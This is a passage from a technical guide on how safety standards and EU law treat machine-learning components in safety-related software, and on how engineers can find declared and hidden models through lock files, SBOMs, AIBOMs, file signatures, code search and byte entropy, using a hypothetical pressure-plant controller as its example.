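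According to the draft, a developer who wanted to use machine learning in a function with a SIL would have to develop both the program that contains the adjustable parameters and the algorithm that trains it to the relevant requirements of the standard. The same is likely to apply to the platform that runs the trained software. Few teams could show that the open-source frameworks people normally use for training, which began as research software, were developed to those requirements. A team that could show this would still face CENELEC's four unsolved challenges.

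The comment period ended on 26 June 2026, but the draft may still change before its planned publication on 25 April 2027. A railway company could already use the draft's interpretation of the table, but the company's assessor would not have to accept it.

### Tool classes and a compiler with a learned component

A *support tool* helps people build or check a product but is not part of it. IEC 61508 and EN 50716 divide such tools into three classes according to the damage a faulty tool could do:

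- **T1** tools produce nothing that ends up in the running program, directly or indirectly. A text editor for requirements is an example.
- **T2** tools check the program. A faulty one can miss a defect but can't introduce one. Test tools and scanners for learned components are in this class.
- **T3** tools produce output that can become part of the running program. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, is the usual example.

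CENELEC's draft adds a note that all three classes can include machine learning. In its examples, a generative AI model that writes documentation from code comments would normally be T1, one that writes test cases would be T2, and one that writes source code would be T3. Having an engineer review every generated line gives the team another chance to catch mistakes, but the code can still reach the product.

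LLVM, a widely used open-source collection of compiler components, has an optional framework called MLGO that puts trained models inside the compiler. One of them decides about *inlining*, which means replacing a call to a function with a copy of the function's contents. Here is a simplified piece of the shutdown program, with pressure in millibars:

```
bool above_limit(int p) { return p >= 2600; }

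if (above_limit(pressure)) close_valve();
```

After inlining, the second statement becomes:

```
if (pressure >= 2600) close_valve();
```

Both versions close the valve at the same pressure. Inlining saves the work of a call, but copying a long function to many places makes the program larger. Compilers normally decide whether to inline using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that engineers wrote and tuned. MLGO's inlining model instead decides from facts about the code, such as the size of the function and the number of places that call it. Google trained the model to make programs smaller and in 2021 reported size reductions of up to 7% compared with LLVM's normal setting for small code.

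A compiler that uses MLGO contains a learned component, but the shutdown program it produces doesn't contain or run that component, just as a program that sorts a list with AlphaDev's algorithm doesn't run AlphaDev's network. A rule that excludes learned components only from the controller would allow MLGO, while a rule that also covers development tools would forbid it.

A bad decision by the model should normally make the program larger or slower rather than wrong, because ordinary compiler code carries out the inlining. But the model can change the program's timing and memory use, and it can create combinations of code that expose an existing compiler bug. MLGO therefore belongs in T3 with the rest of the compiler.

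For a T3 tool, IEC 61508-3:2010 requires documentation, an assessment of how the tool could fail, and evidence that it behaves as documented. The evidence can come from validation and a history of successful use. Without it, the developers need other measures to control the effects of the tool's faults. A history of successful use is weaker evidence for a learned tool if somebody has retrained its model since. For example, many successful builds with a compiler's old model show that the surrounding code works, but they provide little evidence about the new model's outputs.

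The developers also need to be able to rebuild the same program, perhaps ten years later when they fix a fault. Recording the compiler's version number may not be enough, because whoever builds LLVM with MLGO chooses which model to include, so two compilers with the same version number can make different inlining decisions. The record should also contain the options that turned the model on and a checksum of the model.

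CENELEC's draft recommends, but does not require, recording and managing the versions of evolving models, datasets and external services (it uses "should" rather than "shall"). For cloud tools, it suggests measures such as keeping local copies in case the tool disappears or its interfaces change. Keeping a local copy can be impossible if the vendor doesn't let customers download its model. A team can then keep the generated code and treat it as its own source, but it can't repeat the generation.

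The simplest choice for the shutdown controller is to leave MLGO off, which is LLVM's default. The program is small, so making it 7% smaller would hardly justify the extra evidence. A manufacturer that has to fit more code into a device with very little memory might decide differently.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will cover tools in more detail. IEC's summaries list *tool impact classes* from 1 to 3 and a measure called tool error detection in Part 4, and new requirements for support tools in Annex H of Part 3. In the 2025 draft, this annex was compulsory and included classifying a tool in the context of its use. A code generator whose output is independently checked might then need less evidence than one whose output goes straight into the product.

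### Aviation

Aircraft software normally follows DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The standard relies heavily on tracing requirements to code and has no process designed for trained models. A developer who wants to use a trained model has to agree with the aviation authority on another way to provide the evidence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its approach to AI in stages. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, but not advanced automation that acts largely without people. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are jointly writing a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition is for models that learn from examples with known answers before they enter service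 and don't change afterwards, so the aviation approach treats learning in service as a separate and harder problem. A collision-avoidance network with fixed weights could fall within the first edition, unlike the adaptive controller in NASA's F-15.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows learned safety components but requires an outside check for some of them. The check is required for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. To certify one, the manufacturer has to involve a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in.

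Suppose a factory buys a press with a camera and a neural network that stops the press when it detects a hand. If the network keeps learning in the factory, its behaviour is clearly self-evolving. If its weights have been fixed since training, the answer is less clear, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". One can argue that nothing evolves after the sale, or that the behaviour evolved during training and the law is meant to cover this kind of component. A manufacturer that chooses the first reading saves the cost of an assessment but may have to withdraw the product if the authorities disagree.

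The Regulation also forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act outside its defined task and space of movement, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. These systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and the operator or manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act classes many safety uses of AI as high-risk, which permits them subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The 2024 text defines a *safety component* as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. This is broader than the usual meaning in functional safety, because a component with no safety function can qualify if its failure is dangerous.

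Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. The Act's original list of these laws includes the one on pressure equipment, which usually requires such an assessment for devices that keep the pressure within limits. The supplier's network would therefore probably be high-risk if the supplier sold it as part of such a device. The Act also lists safety components used to manage critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

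An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for safety components of products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The plant still can't ignore the risk in the meantime, because IEC 61508 and the existing product laws continue to apply.

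### The rules compared

| Rule | Position on learned components | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3:2010 | AI fault correction is neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended above it; whether this includes all machine learning is disputed | In force |
| IEC 61508, third edition | The 2025 draft covers class I, and class II with TS 22440; it gives no clear route for class III | Vote closes on 13 November |
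| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Three technology classes and six usage levels, without requirements | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Additional requirements for AI in and around safety functions | In preparation |
| EN 50716 | Neutral at basic integrity, apparently not recommended from SIL 1 | In force; amendment in draft |
| Aviation guidance | Fixed models first; learning in service comes later | EASA proposal and draft industry standard |
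| EU Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment for self-evolving safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for many safety components | Duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

Governance software mostly falls outside the functional-safety standards. The plant's policy engine is an exception, because changing the pressure limit modifies the safety function, and IEC 61508 has requirements for modifications. The AI Act reaches further, since it treats some decisions as high-risk even when there is no physical danger, such as a public agency's use of AI to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. A neural network that did Robodebt's job in Europe could well be high-risk, but Robodebt's income-averaging rule would probably not count as AI, because people wrote the rule and the computer only applied it.

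No rule in the table forbids a software company from putting a learned component in its release gate or audit log. A company that wants to exclude them has to write its own rule and decide whether that rule also covers the compiler.

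## Finding learned components that are declared

Suppose the plant's own rule bans learned components from the shutdown controller and requires written approval for any in the operator display. The easiest way to start checking the software against this rule is to search what developers have already recorded in manifests, lock files and software bills of materials (SBOMs). A computer can search these records in seconds every time the software changes, but it will miss any learned component that nobody recorded.

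### A search of the dependency graph

Most lock files list, for each package, the other packages it needs. A scanner can turn this into a *graph*, a set of points joined by arrows, with an arrow from each package to every package it needs. The basic search has three steps:

1. Build the graph from the lock file, starting with the product.
2. Mark every package whose name is on a list of machine-learning packages.
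3. From each marked package, follow the arrows backwards to the product and write down every path.

A scanner's results depend heavily on its list of packages. The list should include inference runtimes such as ONNX Runtime, and frameworks such as PyTorch and scikit-learn, which developers use to train and run models. It should also include client packages for models on remote servers and packages that come with their own model, such as magika. ICU4X's segmenter uses no framework or runtime, so a scanner will find it only if it is listed by name.

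numpy should not be on the list. Most machine-learning packages need it, but so do many programs that only do arithmetic, and marking it would cause far too many false alarms. Even a good match is only a reason to look for a model.

### Ten packages from the operator display

The example below adds an *optional extra* and a test tool to the operator display. An optional extra is a set of packages that people can choose to add when they install a program. The display's extra, `forecast`, uses scikit-learn to predict the pressure. The test tool, screen-check, is an invented program that reads the text on screenshots.

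```
operator-display
├── trend-charts
│   └── numpy
├── controller-link
├── markitdown
│   ├── beautifulsoup4
│   └── magika
│       ├── click
│       ├── numpy
│       └── onnxruntime
├── scikit-learn          only with the extra "forecast"
│   └── numpy
└── screen-check          only for tests
    └── onnxruntime
```

The diagram leaves out some real dependencies. numpy and onnxruntime appear more than once but count once each, which makes ten packages.

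Suppose nobody has put magika on the list yet. The scanner marks onnxruntime and scikit-learn. It then looks for the packages that need onnxruntime and finds magika and screen-check. Only markitdown needs magika, and the display itself needs markitdown and screen-check. scikit-learn is one step from the display. This gives three paths:

| Path | When it applies | What the engineers should do |
|---|---|---|
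| operator-display → markitdown → magika → onnxruntime | Every installation | Look for a model in magika |
| operator-display → screen-check → onnxruntime | Tests only | Assess screen-check as a support tool |
| operator-display → scikit-learn | Only with `forecast` | Make sure the plant doesn't install the extra |

Someone who read only the display's manifest would recognise scikit-learn among the five names, though the plant may never install it, and would miss onnxruntime, which is in every copy of the display.

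The engineers need all the paths to onnxruntime. A scanner that showed only the shortest would show the one through screen-check, and a reviewer might dismiss the match because screen-check is a test tool. Removing onnxruntime also requires knowing every path. If the developers drop only markitdown, onnxruntime stays in the lock file because screen-check still depends on it.

Listing every path can get out of hand, though. Imagine ten layers of two packages, in which each package needs both packages in the next layer. With only 20 packages, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from the top to a marked package at the bottom. A scanner can avoid this by first answering a simpler question: can the product reach a marked package through the arrows that a normal installation follows? For the display, ignoring tests and extras, the search goes like this:

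- Round 1 reaches trend-charts, controller-link and markitdown.
- Round 2 adds numpy, beautifulsoup4 and magika.
- Round 3 adds click and onnxruntime, and there is nothing left to add.

The answer is yes, because of onnxruntime. This search follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even for thousands of packages. The scanner can then report only the packages at the two ends of each path. In this example, those are markitdown, which the plant's developers chose, and magika, which uses the runtime.

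Many lock files include the product's own extras but leave out a third-party package's extras unless a developer has requested them. Requesting one later changes the lock file, so the team has to repeat the search after every change to the file.

### Errors of SBOM generators

Many projects have a manifest but no lock file, so teams often rely on an SBOM generator, a program that is supposed to identify a project's components. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four generators on 7,876 open-source projects in nine languages. They found no lock file in 93% of the Python projects, 56% of the Rust projects and 47% of the JavaScript projects.

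Nobody had a correct list of components for so many projects, so they compared the generators with each other. If A and B are the sets of packages that two generators report for a project, their similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of packages in both lists divided by the number in either. If one generator reports ten packages, another reports eight and six are the same, the similarity is 6/12, or one half. For most projects the similarity was low. Some of the disagreement may only be about spelling, because the comparison included version numbers and one generator may write "v1.0.0" where another writes "1.0.0".

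In a smaller but more informative test, Yu and colleagues simulated an installation with pip, Python's package manager, to get the correct list of packages for Python manifests in the common `requirements.txt` format. *Precision* is the share of reported packages that were correct, and *recall* is the share of correct packages that the generator reported.

| Generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
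| Trivy | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Syft | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GitHub Dependency Graph | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Three of the generators missed at least 90% of the packages, mainly because they did not look up transitive dependencies, which make up about 74% of Python dependencies in the study. Trivy and Syft also dropped any dependency without an exact version, and only 46% of the packages in these manifests had one.

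Suppose the display's manifest contains the line `markitdown>=0.1`, which allows any version from 0.1 onwards. The tested versions of Trivy and Syft would have reported nothing for this line, and GitHub's generator would have listed markitdown but not magika or onnxruntime. An engineer who searched any of these SBOMs for machine-learning packages would have found none for this part of the display.

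The generators gave no warning when they skipped lines they could not interpret. Someone could exploit this to hide a package, for example by moving its entry to a second file that the manifest refers to. Developers also use such references without meaning to hide anything, and the study found them in more than 50 manifests.

All four researchers were affiliated with Deepbits, a company that has its own SBOM tools, and the generators have changed since. But Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, found part of the problem again in much newer versions. They tested five generators on small programs in six languages, using packages they had written themselves so they knew the right answer. They supplied a lock file wherever possible. The generators found most of the packages that a package manager had installed, but Syft and Trivy still missed Python dependencies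 without an exact version. No generator detected source code copied from another project.

Lock files seem to make the biggest difference to how accurate and consistent SBOMs are. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, studied 2,414 repositories and concluded that lock files from strong package managers make accurate and consistent SBOMs possible. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), however, found agreement between generators on packages as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. The two results are compatible if most of the disagreement comes from projects without lock files, or from generators writing the same package name differently.

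Yu and colleagues recommend getting a lock file from a simulated installation and generating the SBOM from that file. This works well for a program the team is about to build. For a program built last year, a simulated installation today may select newer versions of packages than the ones in the product, and a newer version may have added or removed a model.

An SBOM also has to record which package needs which. Otherwise, the scanner can mark onnxruntime but can't trace it to markitdown. Generators record these dependencies in very different ways, according to a conference abstract from OpenSSF (2026) covering 468,550 SBOMs from 93,445 repositories. If the plant gets an SBOM without them, the engineers can still reject the product, but they will have trouble telling the supplier what to remove.

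### Packages that a program imports but doesn't declare

A program can use a package that its manifest doesn't name. In Python, `import onnxruntime` works whenever onnxruntime is installed, even if only as another package's dependency. Since magika already depends on onnxruntime, one of the display's developers could use it to run a gauge reader and forget to add it to the manifest.

The lock file would still contain onnxruntime, so the search would mark it. But in the installed display, the only dependency path to onnxruntime would go through magika. The engineers might examine magika's file-type model, approve it and never find out that the display runs a second model.

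The search misses the package if the lock file doesn't list it either. This can happen when an administrator has installed onnxruntime on the control-room computer for another program. The display then works on that computer but fails on a new one.

To find such packages, a scanner can collect the import lines in the source code and compare them with the manifest. Suppose the display's code imports these:

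| Import | Where it comes from | Declared in the manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| `json` | Part of Python | Not necessary |
| `trend_charts` | trend-charts | Yes |
| `markitdown` | markitdown | Yes |
| `numpy` | numpy, through trend-charts | No |
| `onnxruntime` | onnxruntime, through magika | No |

The comparison shows that numpy and onnxruntime are missing from the manifest, but only onnxruntime is a reason to look for a model. To make this comparison, the scanner needs a table that maps import names to package names, because the two can differ. For example, programs import scikit-learn as `sklearn` and beautifulsoup4 as `bs4`.

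The team can also run the tests on an empty computer after installing only the packages in the lock file. If the program needs a package that the lock file doesn't list, it normally stops with an error. This check misses code that tries to import onnxruntime and continues without it if the import fails. Such a program would pass the tests without a model, then run one in the control room if onnxruntime is installed there.

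Few teams are likely to get this comparison from their SBOM generator. Of the five generators that Reichmann and colleagues examined, only cdxgen read source files to find dependencies, and it did so only if the user changed the default options.

### Model records in CycloneDX and SPDX

The list of machine-learning packages would be unnecessary if suppliers recorded each model in the SBOM. Both common formats allow this, CycloneDX since version 1.5, published in June 2023, and SPDX since version 3.0, published in 2024 (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*). People often call an SBOM with such records an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

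In CycloneDX, every component has a type, such as "library" or "application". A model has the type `machine-learning-model`. Here is a shortened entry for the model in magika, with an invented name and version:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "file-type-model",
  "name": "file-type-model",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(checksum of the model file)" }
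  ],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
      "task": "file-type identification"
    }
  }
}
```

A separate part of the SBOM links the model to the package that uses it:

```
{ "ref": "magika", "dependsOn": ["file-type-model", "onnxruntime"] }
```

With these two entries, the scanner can mark the model by its type and trace it to markitdown as before. The entry doesn't depend on a runtime, so it would work equally well for the neural network in ICU4X.

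SPDX 3 divides its fields into profiles for different purposes, and one of these profiles is for AI. The main differences in naming are as follows:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Component of type `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` |
| Kind of model and settings | `modelParameters` in the model card | `typeOfModel`, `hyperparameter` |
| Training data | Component of type `data` | `DatasetPackage`, with the relationship `trainedOn` |
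| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` in the model card | `limitation` |

*Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a program that checks SBOMs, uses the CycloneDX fields to cover points from a discussion paper by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

The formats can record a model, but somebody still has to write the record. Python's package metadata has no field for a model, so a generator that reads only metadata can list magika and onnxruntime but not the weights file. Studies of SBOM generators barely address this problem. Reichmann and colleagues counted only applications, frameworks and libraries, so recording a model would not have improved a generator's results.

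A recipient also has to decide whether to believe the record. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) argues that neither format can prove which data or code produced a model, and proposes a format with signed records. But a checksum lets the plant confirm that the model file is the one the supplier listed, which is enough to enforce a ban on learned components. How the supplier trained the model matters only if the plant is considering approving it.

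### Official guidance on SBOMs for AI

CISA's SBOM baseline has no AI-specific fields. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), CISA accepts that ordinary SBOMs miss information such as model cards, but for now it refers readers to guidance the G7 published in May. The baseline does require an SBOM to name the tool that generated it, so the plant's engineers can check whether that tool is known for dropping packages.

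The G7 (2026) document is the work of the countries' cybersecurity agencies, with Italy and Germany in the lead and the European Commission taking part. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* lists its seven groups of information:

- **Metadata** about the SBOM
- **System properties**
- **Models**, including the name, version, licence, checksums and facts about the training
- **Datasets**, including their origin, possible biases and whether they contain sensitive data
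- **Infrastructure**
- **Security properties**, such as access controls
- **Performance indicators**

The guidance is not binding, although IT-Administrator expects that some G7 countries could make parts of it compulsory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the guidance sets out what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI and is likely to change as AI develops. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the agencies consider such an SBOM "not sufficient" for supply-chain security unless people connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

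For a supplier of an AI product, the group on models covers most of what the plant would want to know. But a supplier that doesn't think of its product as AI may never consult guidance for AI systems. A company that sells an operator display with a document converter, for example, may not know that the converter contains a model. The plant would do better to ask for the name, version and checksum of every trained model in the product, including those in its dependencies, because this at least gives the supplier a reason to search.

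### How complete AIBOMs are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. These were all the models with more than 100 downloads, out of a total of 2.9 million. The AIBOMs came from a generator by OWASP, a software security non-profit, not from the models' publishers. The generator collected what it could from each model's page and put it into the CycloneDX format.

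The generator also gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and multiplies each category's available points by the share of its fields that have content.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
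| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57 points. Deductions for missing important fields reduce the average to 54.3, and the best AIBOM scored 68.7.

Even 54 overstates how complete the AIBOMs are. Every model gets the 20 points for required fields because they only require the generator to produce a valid file. Almost every AIBOM also has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions are more than placeholder text. The generator found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%.

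The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every AIBOM. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 publishers described what their model was for, and the paper acknowledges that the generator's extraction method may affect the results.

These gaps matter less for finding learned components, because the search needs only the model's name, type and version, and every AIBOM had all three. The bigger limitation is that the generator can describe a model on Hugging Face only if somebody already knows the model's name, so it can't discover that the operator display uses one.

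### Models that developers name only in their code

Many programs download a model from a site such as Hugging Face when they run. The developer writes the model's name in the source code, for example:

```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")
```

This line needs the `transformers` package, which normally appears in the manifest and the lock file. The model appears in neither because it is not a package.

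Yasmin and colleagues studied where developers record such models. They started with 28,575 projects that load models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, a similar site. They kept those with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and drew a random sample of 650. In 401 of these, the models did some of the program's main work. Most of the others were tutorials or tools for other developers. They traced the loading commands through the code of the 401 projects and searched the projects' other files for the models' names.

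| Where the project names its models | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the source code | 236 | 58.9% |
| Some of them also outside the code | 80 | 20.0% |
| All of them also outside the code | 85 | 21.2% |

The paper describes the last group as declaring its models in a central file. That file is usually the README, which introduces the project to human readers. Only 23 of the 401 projects, about 6%, listed all their models in a configuration file. A scanner that read every configuration file could find at least one model name in 55 projects, or 14%. A scanner that read only package manifests would find model names in even fewer projects.

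About half of the projects used several models (52.6% according to the paper's abstract, or 208 of 401, 51.9%, according to its detailed counts). Of these projects, 13.5% listed everything outside the code, compared with 29.5% of projects with a single model. In 149 projects, some of the models were interchangeable, so a setting could determine which one ran. The engineers would have to check every model the setting allows.

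Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version for any model, and they did so only in the code. Without a specified version, the program normally gets the publisher's current one, so the model can change while the lock file stays the same.

A scanner that reads only manifests would probably still flag most of these projects, because they need packages such as transformers or PyTorch, which developers usually declare. The study did not measure how often developers declare them. It also covers popular projects built around models, so it provides little evidence about a program like the display, where a small model has a minor role.

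If the plant excludes all learned components, its engineers may be able to reject a package simply because it declares a machine-learning framework, without identifying the model. To approve a package, they need to know which models it loads and in which versions, and for most of the projects in this study they would have to read the code to find out.

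## Finding learned components that are not declared

A model can be part of the operator display without appearing in any manifest, lock file or SBOM. To find it, the engineers have to examine the display's files, source code, compiled libraries and runtime behavior. This example assumes that the display contains the following five unrecorded learned components, all hypothetical except the ICU4X one.

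| Component | Where its weights are | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reader | In a LiteRT file that a developer named `gauge.dat` | The first bytes of the file |
| Vibration monitor | In an encrypted file | The file's randomness, or the computer's memory while the monitor runs |
| Thai line breaker (ICU4X) | Inside the compiled program | A reviewer who reads the code or knows the package |
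| Alarm sorter | On a website, until an operator first opens the alarm list | The source code, or a record of downloads |
| Translator | On a remote server | The source code, or a record of network connections |

### File signatures

Many file formats have a *signature*, a fixed sequence of bytes near the start that identifies the format whatever the file's name is. In a LiteRT model, the characters `TFL3` start at byte 4, counting from 0. The gauge reader's file might begin like this:

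```
1C 00 00 00 54 46 4C 33
            T  F  L  3
```

A scanner that reads the first eight bytes of every file would find this model despite its name. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) lists the identifying marks of LiteRT, ONNX and two PyTorch formats (TorchScript and ExecuTorch). The table adds GGUF, a common format for language models that run on a user's own computer, and safetensors, the usual format on Hugging Face.

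| Format | What to look for |
|---|---|
| LiteRT | `TFL3` at byte 4 |
| GGUF | `GGUF` at byte 0 |
| safetensors | An eight-byte number, then that many bytes of JSON text |
| TorchScript | A ZIP archive with folders named `code` and `data` and files named `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl` |
| ExecuTorch | `ET` and two digits, then `eh` and two digits |
| ONNX | No fixed signature |

A safetensors file has no identifying word, but its layout is easy to check. The first eight bytes give the length of the JSON text that follows, which lists each block of weights with its type, shape and position. Few other files would pass this check.

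ONNX models are harder to detect because they are stored using Protocol Buffers, a general data format that many programs use for other purposes. Guyomard and colleagues look for layer types that start with `onnx::`, but a valid ONNX model doesn't have to contain that text. It is more reliable to open each candidate file with the ONNX library and check whether it contains a network. This takes longer, so a scanner might try it only on files above a certain size.

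Some file formats are too general for a signature to show that a file holds a model. Developers often save scikit-learn models in Python's pickle format, which can store almost any Python object, including a list of window positions. A scanner also has to unpack archives before checking the files inside. Even then it would miss the vibration monitor, whose encryption hides the signature, and the Thai line breaker, which has no model file.

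### What Syft catalogues

Anchore's Syft, one of the SBOM generators that missed most Python packages in the test by Yu and colleagues, now also lists model files. Version 1.38.0 added support for GGUF models in November 2025, according to release notes on SourceForge (2025). The package description for version 1.42.0 in Anchore's *Syft* (2026) still mentions only GGUF, but Anchore's *Capabilities*, the current list of what Syft can recognise, also includes safetensors.

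Those are the only two model formats on the list. ONNX isn't there yet, though a reply about AI bills of materials on the company's forum included it among the formats under consideration. Magika's model runs on ONNX Runtime, so Syft would probably leave it out.

The list gives the two formats as file-name patterns, `*.gguf` and `*.safetensors`. A developer who renames `model.gguf` to `model.bin` would hide it from Syft, probably without meaning to. Syft would miss the gauge reader both because it doesn't cover LiteRT and because the file's name ends in `.dat`.

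Syft can also recognise about 80 well-known programs and libraries, such as the Python interpreter and the nginx web server, from their files, but none of these is an inference runtime. However, it records which libraries a compiled program imports and which functions a library exports, so an engineer could search that output for names such as `onnxruntime`.

GGUF and safetensors are mostly formats for large models, so Syft may work better for a company checking where it runs chatbots than for a plant looking for a small classifier in a document converter.

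### Searching source code

If the engineers have the source code, they can search it for calls that load or run a model. For the gauge reader, they might find this line:

```
reader = Interpreter(model_path="gauge.dat")
```

The call shows that `gauge.dat` is a model. Other useful search terms are `InferenceSession`, which loads a model into ONNX Runtime, and `from_pretrained`. A code search can also find the alarm sorter and the translator because, even if the weights are elsewhere, the program needs code to download a model or contact a server.

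A simple text search fails when the developer writes the same thing less directly:

```
engine = importlib.import_module(settings["engine"])
reader = engine.Interpreter(model_path=settings["file"])
```

The names of the runtime and the model are now in a settings file, so searching the code for the runtime's name finds nothing. Searching for `Interpreter` still works, but many programs use that word for something else. A better scanner parses the code and traces each value to its origin, as Yasmin and colleagues did to find the models in 401 projects.

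How well a scanner finds undeclared components can depend on the programming language. Cisco's *AI BOM* scanner covers seven languages but analyses Python in the most depth. In the others, including Java, Rust and C#, it looks mainly for imports of packages on a list and for model names written out in full in the code. Engineers checking a shutdown controller written in Rust would therefore have to do more of the search themselves.

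A program may contain a loading call that it never runs. The display's `forecast` extra contains such calls, but the plant may never install it. The engineers can check which code the plant's version includes and whether any of it leads to those calls.

### Names in compiled libraries

Suppliers often deliver only the compiled program. It usually still contains some readable text, such as error messages and the names of *exported symbols*, the functions that a library offers to other programs. Two studies used this text to find machine learning in thousands of Android apps. Their counts are out of date, but the studies show what such a search can miss.

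*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined the 500 most popular free apps in each of 33 categories, 16,500 in all, collected in June 2018 and again in September. The researchers' tool searched compiled libraries for text typical of 16 deep-learning frameworks. Libraries built with TensorFlow, for example, always seemed to contain `TF_AllocateTensor`. For frameworks written in Java, the tool looked for the names of classes and methods.

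The researchers found 211 apps with deep learning in September, up from 166 in June. In 34 of the 211 (16%), the developers had used none of the known frameworks, so a search for framework names alone would have missed them. The tool found these apps by searching for general terms such as "neural network", "convolution" and "lstm", and the researchers then checked them by hand to remove false alarms.

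Finding the models themselves was harder. Xu and colleagues extracted models from only 71 of the 211 apps. In the other 140, the developers may have hidden the model well or let the app download it later. So if a scanner finds a runtime but no model, the program may still use one.

Xu and colleagues checked the apps they found but did not measure how many they missed. Their method would have missed any app that used no known framework and contained none of the general terms. They also acknowledge that it could count an app that includes a framework but never uses it.

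*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tool, ModelXRay. It scanned 46,753 apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and reported 1,468 with an on-device model. In a test on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without, it raised no false alarms but missed 30 apps, all built on less common frameworks whose names were not in its dictionary.

The reported false negative rate is 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 test apps. The usual definition counts only the apps that contain machine learning, which gives 30 out of 219, or 13.7%. The second figure is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know how often a learned component would escape detection, but it may still be too low. People had to recognise machine learning in those 219 apps to include them in the test, so the test probably left out the best-hidden models.

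The false alarm rate was also higher outside the test. Sun and colleagues checked 100 of the apps that ModelXRay had reported and found that three had no machine learning.

Developers can give model files any name. In a check of 100 apps, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and in two of the stores the most common ending for a model file was `.bin`, which does not indicate what the file contains. ModelXRay therefore searched by folder as well as by name, accepting any file in a folder called `models`, for example. It then discarded files of 8 kilobytes or less, files with unlikely endings such as `.jpg`, and all files in apps without a machine-learning library. In samples of 100 reported files each, 91 from the Chinese stores and 97 from Google Play were models.

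These filters suited a survey, where missing a few apps hardly changes the totals. At the plant, the last filter would discard any model that runs on code the developers wrote themselves, even if its name clearly identified it as a model.

### Byte entropy and encrypted models

An encrypted file looks like random bytes. A scanner can measure this with *entropy*, which depends on how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur:

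H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, and the sum runs over the values that occur. H ranges from 0, when every byte is the same, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common.

Weights are less random than they look. A program that stores a weight as a 32-bit number uses four bytes. One of them gives the sign and most of the information about the size. For every weight between about 0.008 and 2, positive or negative, this byte has one of only eight values. Suppose a model has only weights in this range, these eight values are equally common and the other three bytes are completely random. Each of the eight values then makes up

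1/4 × 1/8 + 3/4 × 1/256 ≈ 3.42%

of the file, and each of the other 248 values makes up 3/4 × 1/256 ≈ 0.29%. The entropy is

H ≈ 8 × 0.0342 × 4.87 + 248 × 0.0029 × 8.42 ≈ 7.4

Sun and colleagues measured similar values. In one Chinese store, unencrypted models typically had an entropy between 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted models were close to 8. ModelXRay treated a model file as encrypted if its entropy reached 7.99.

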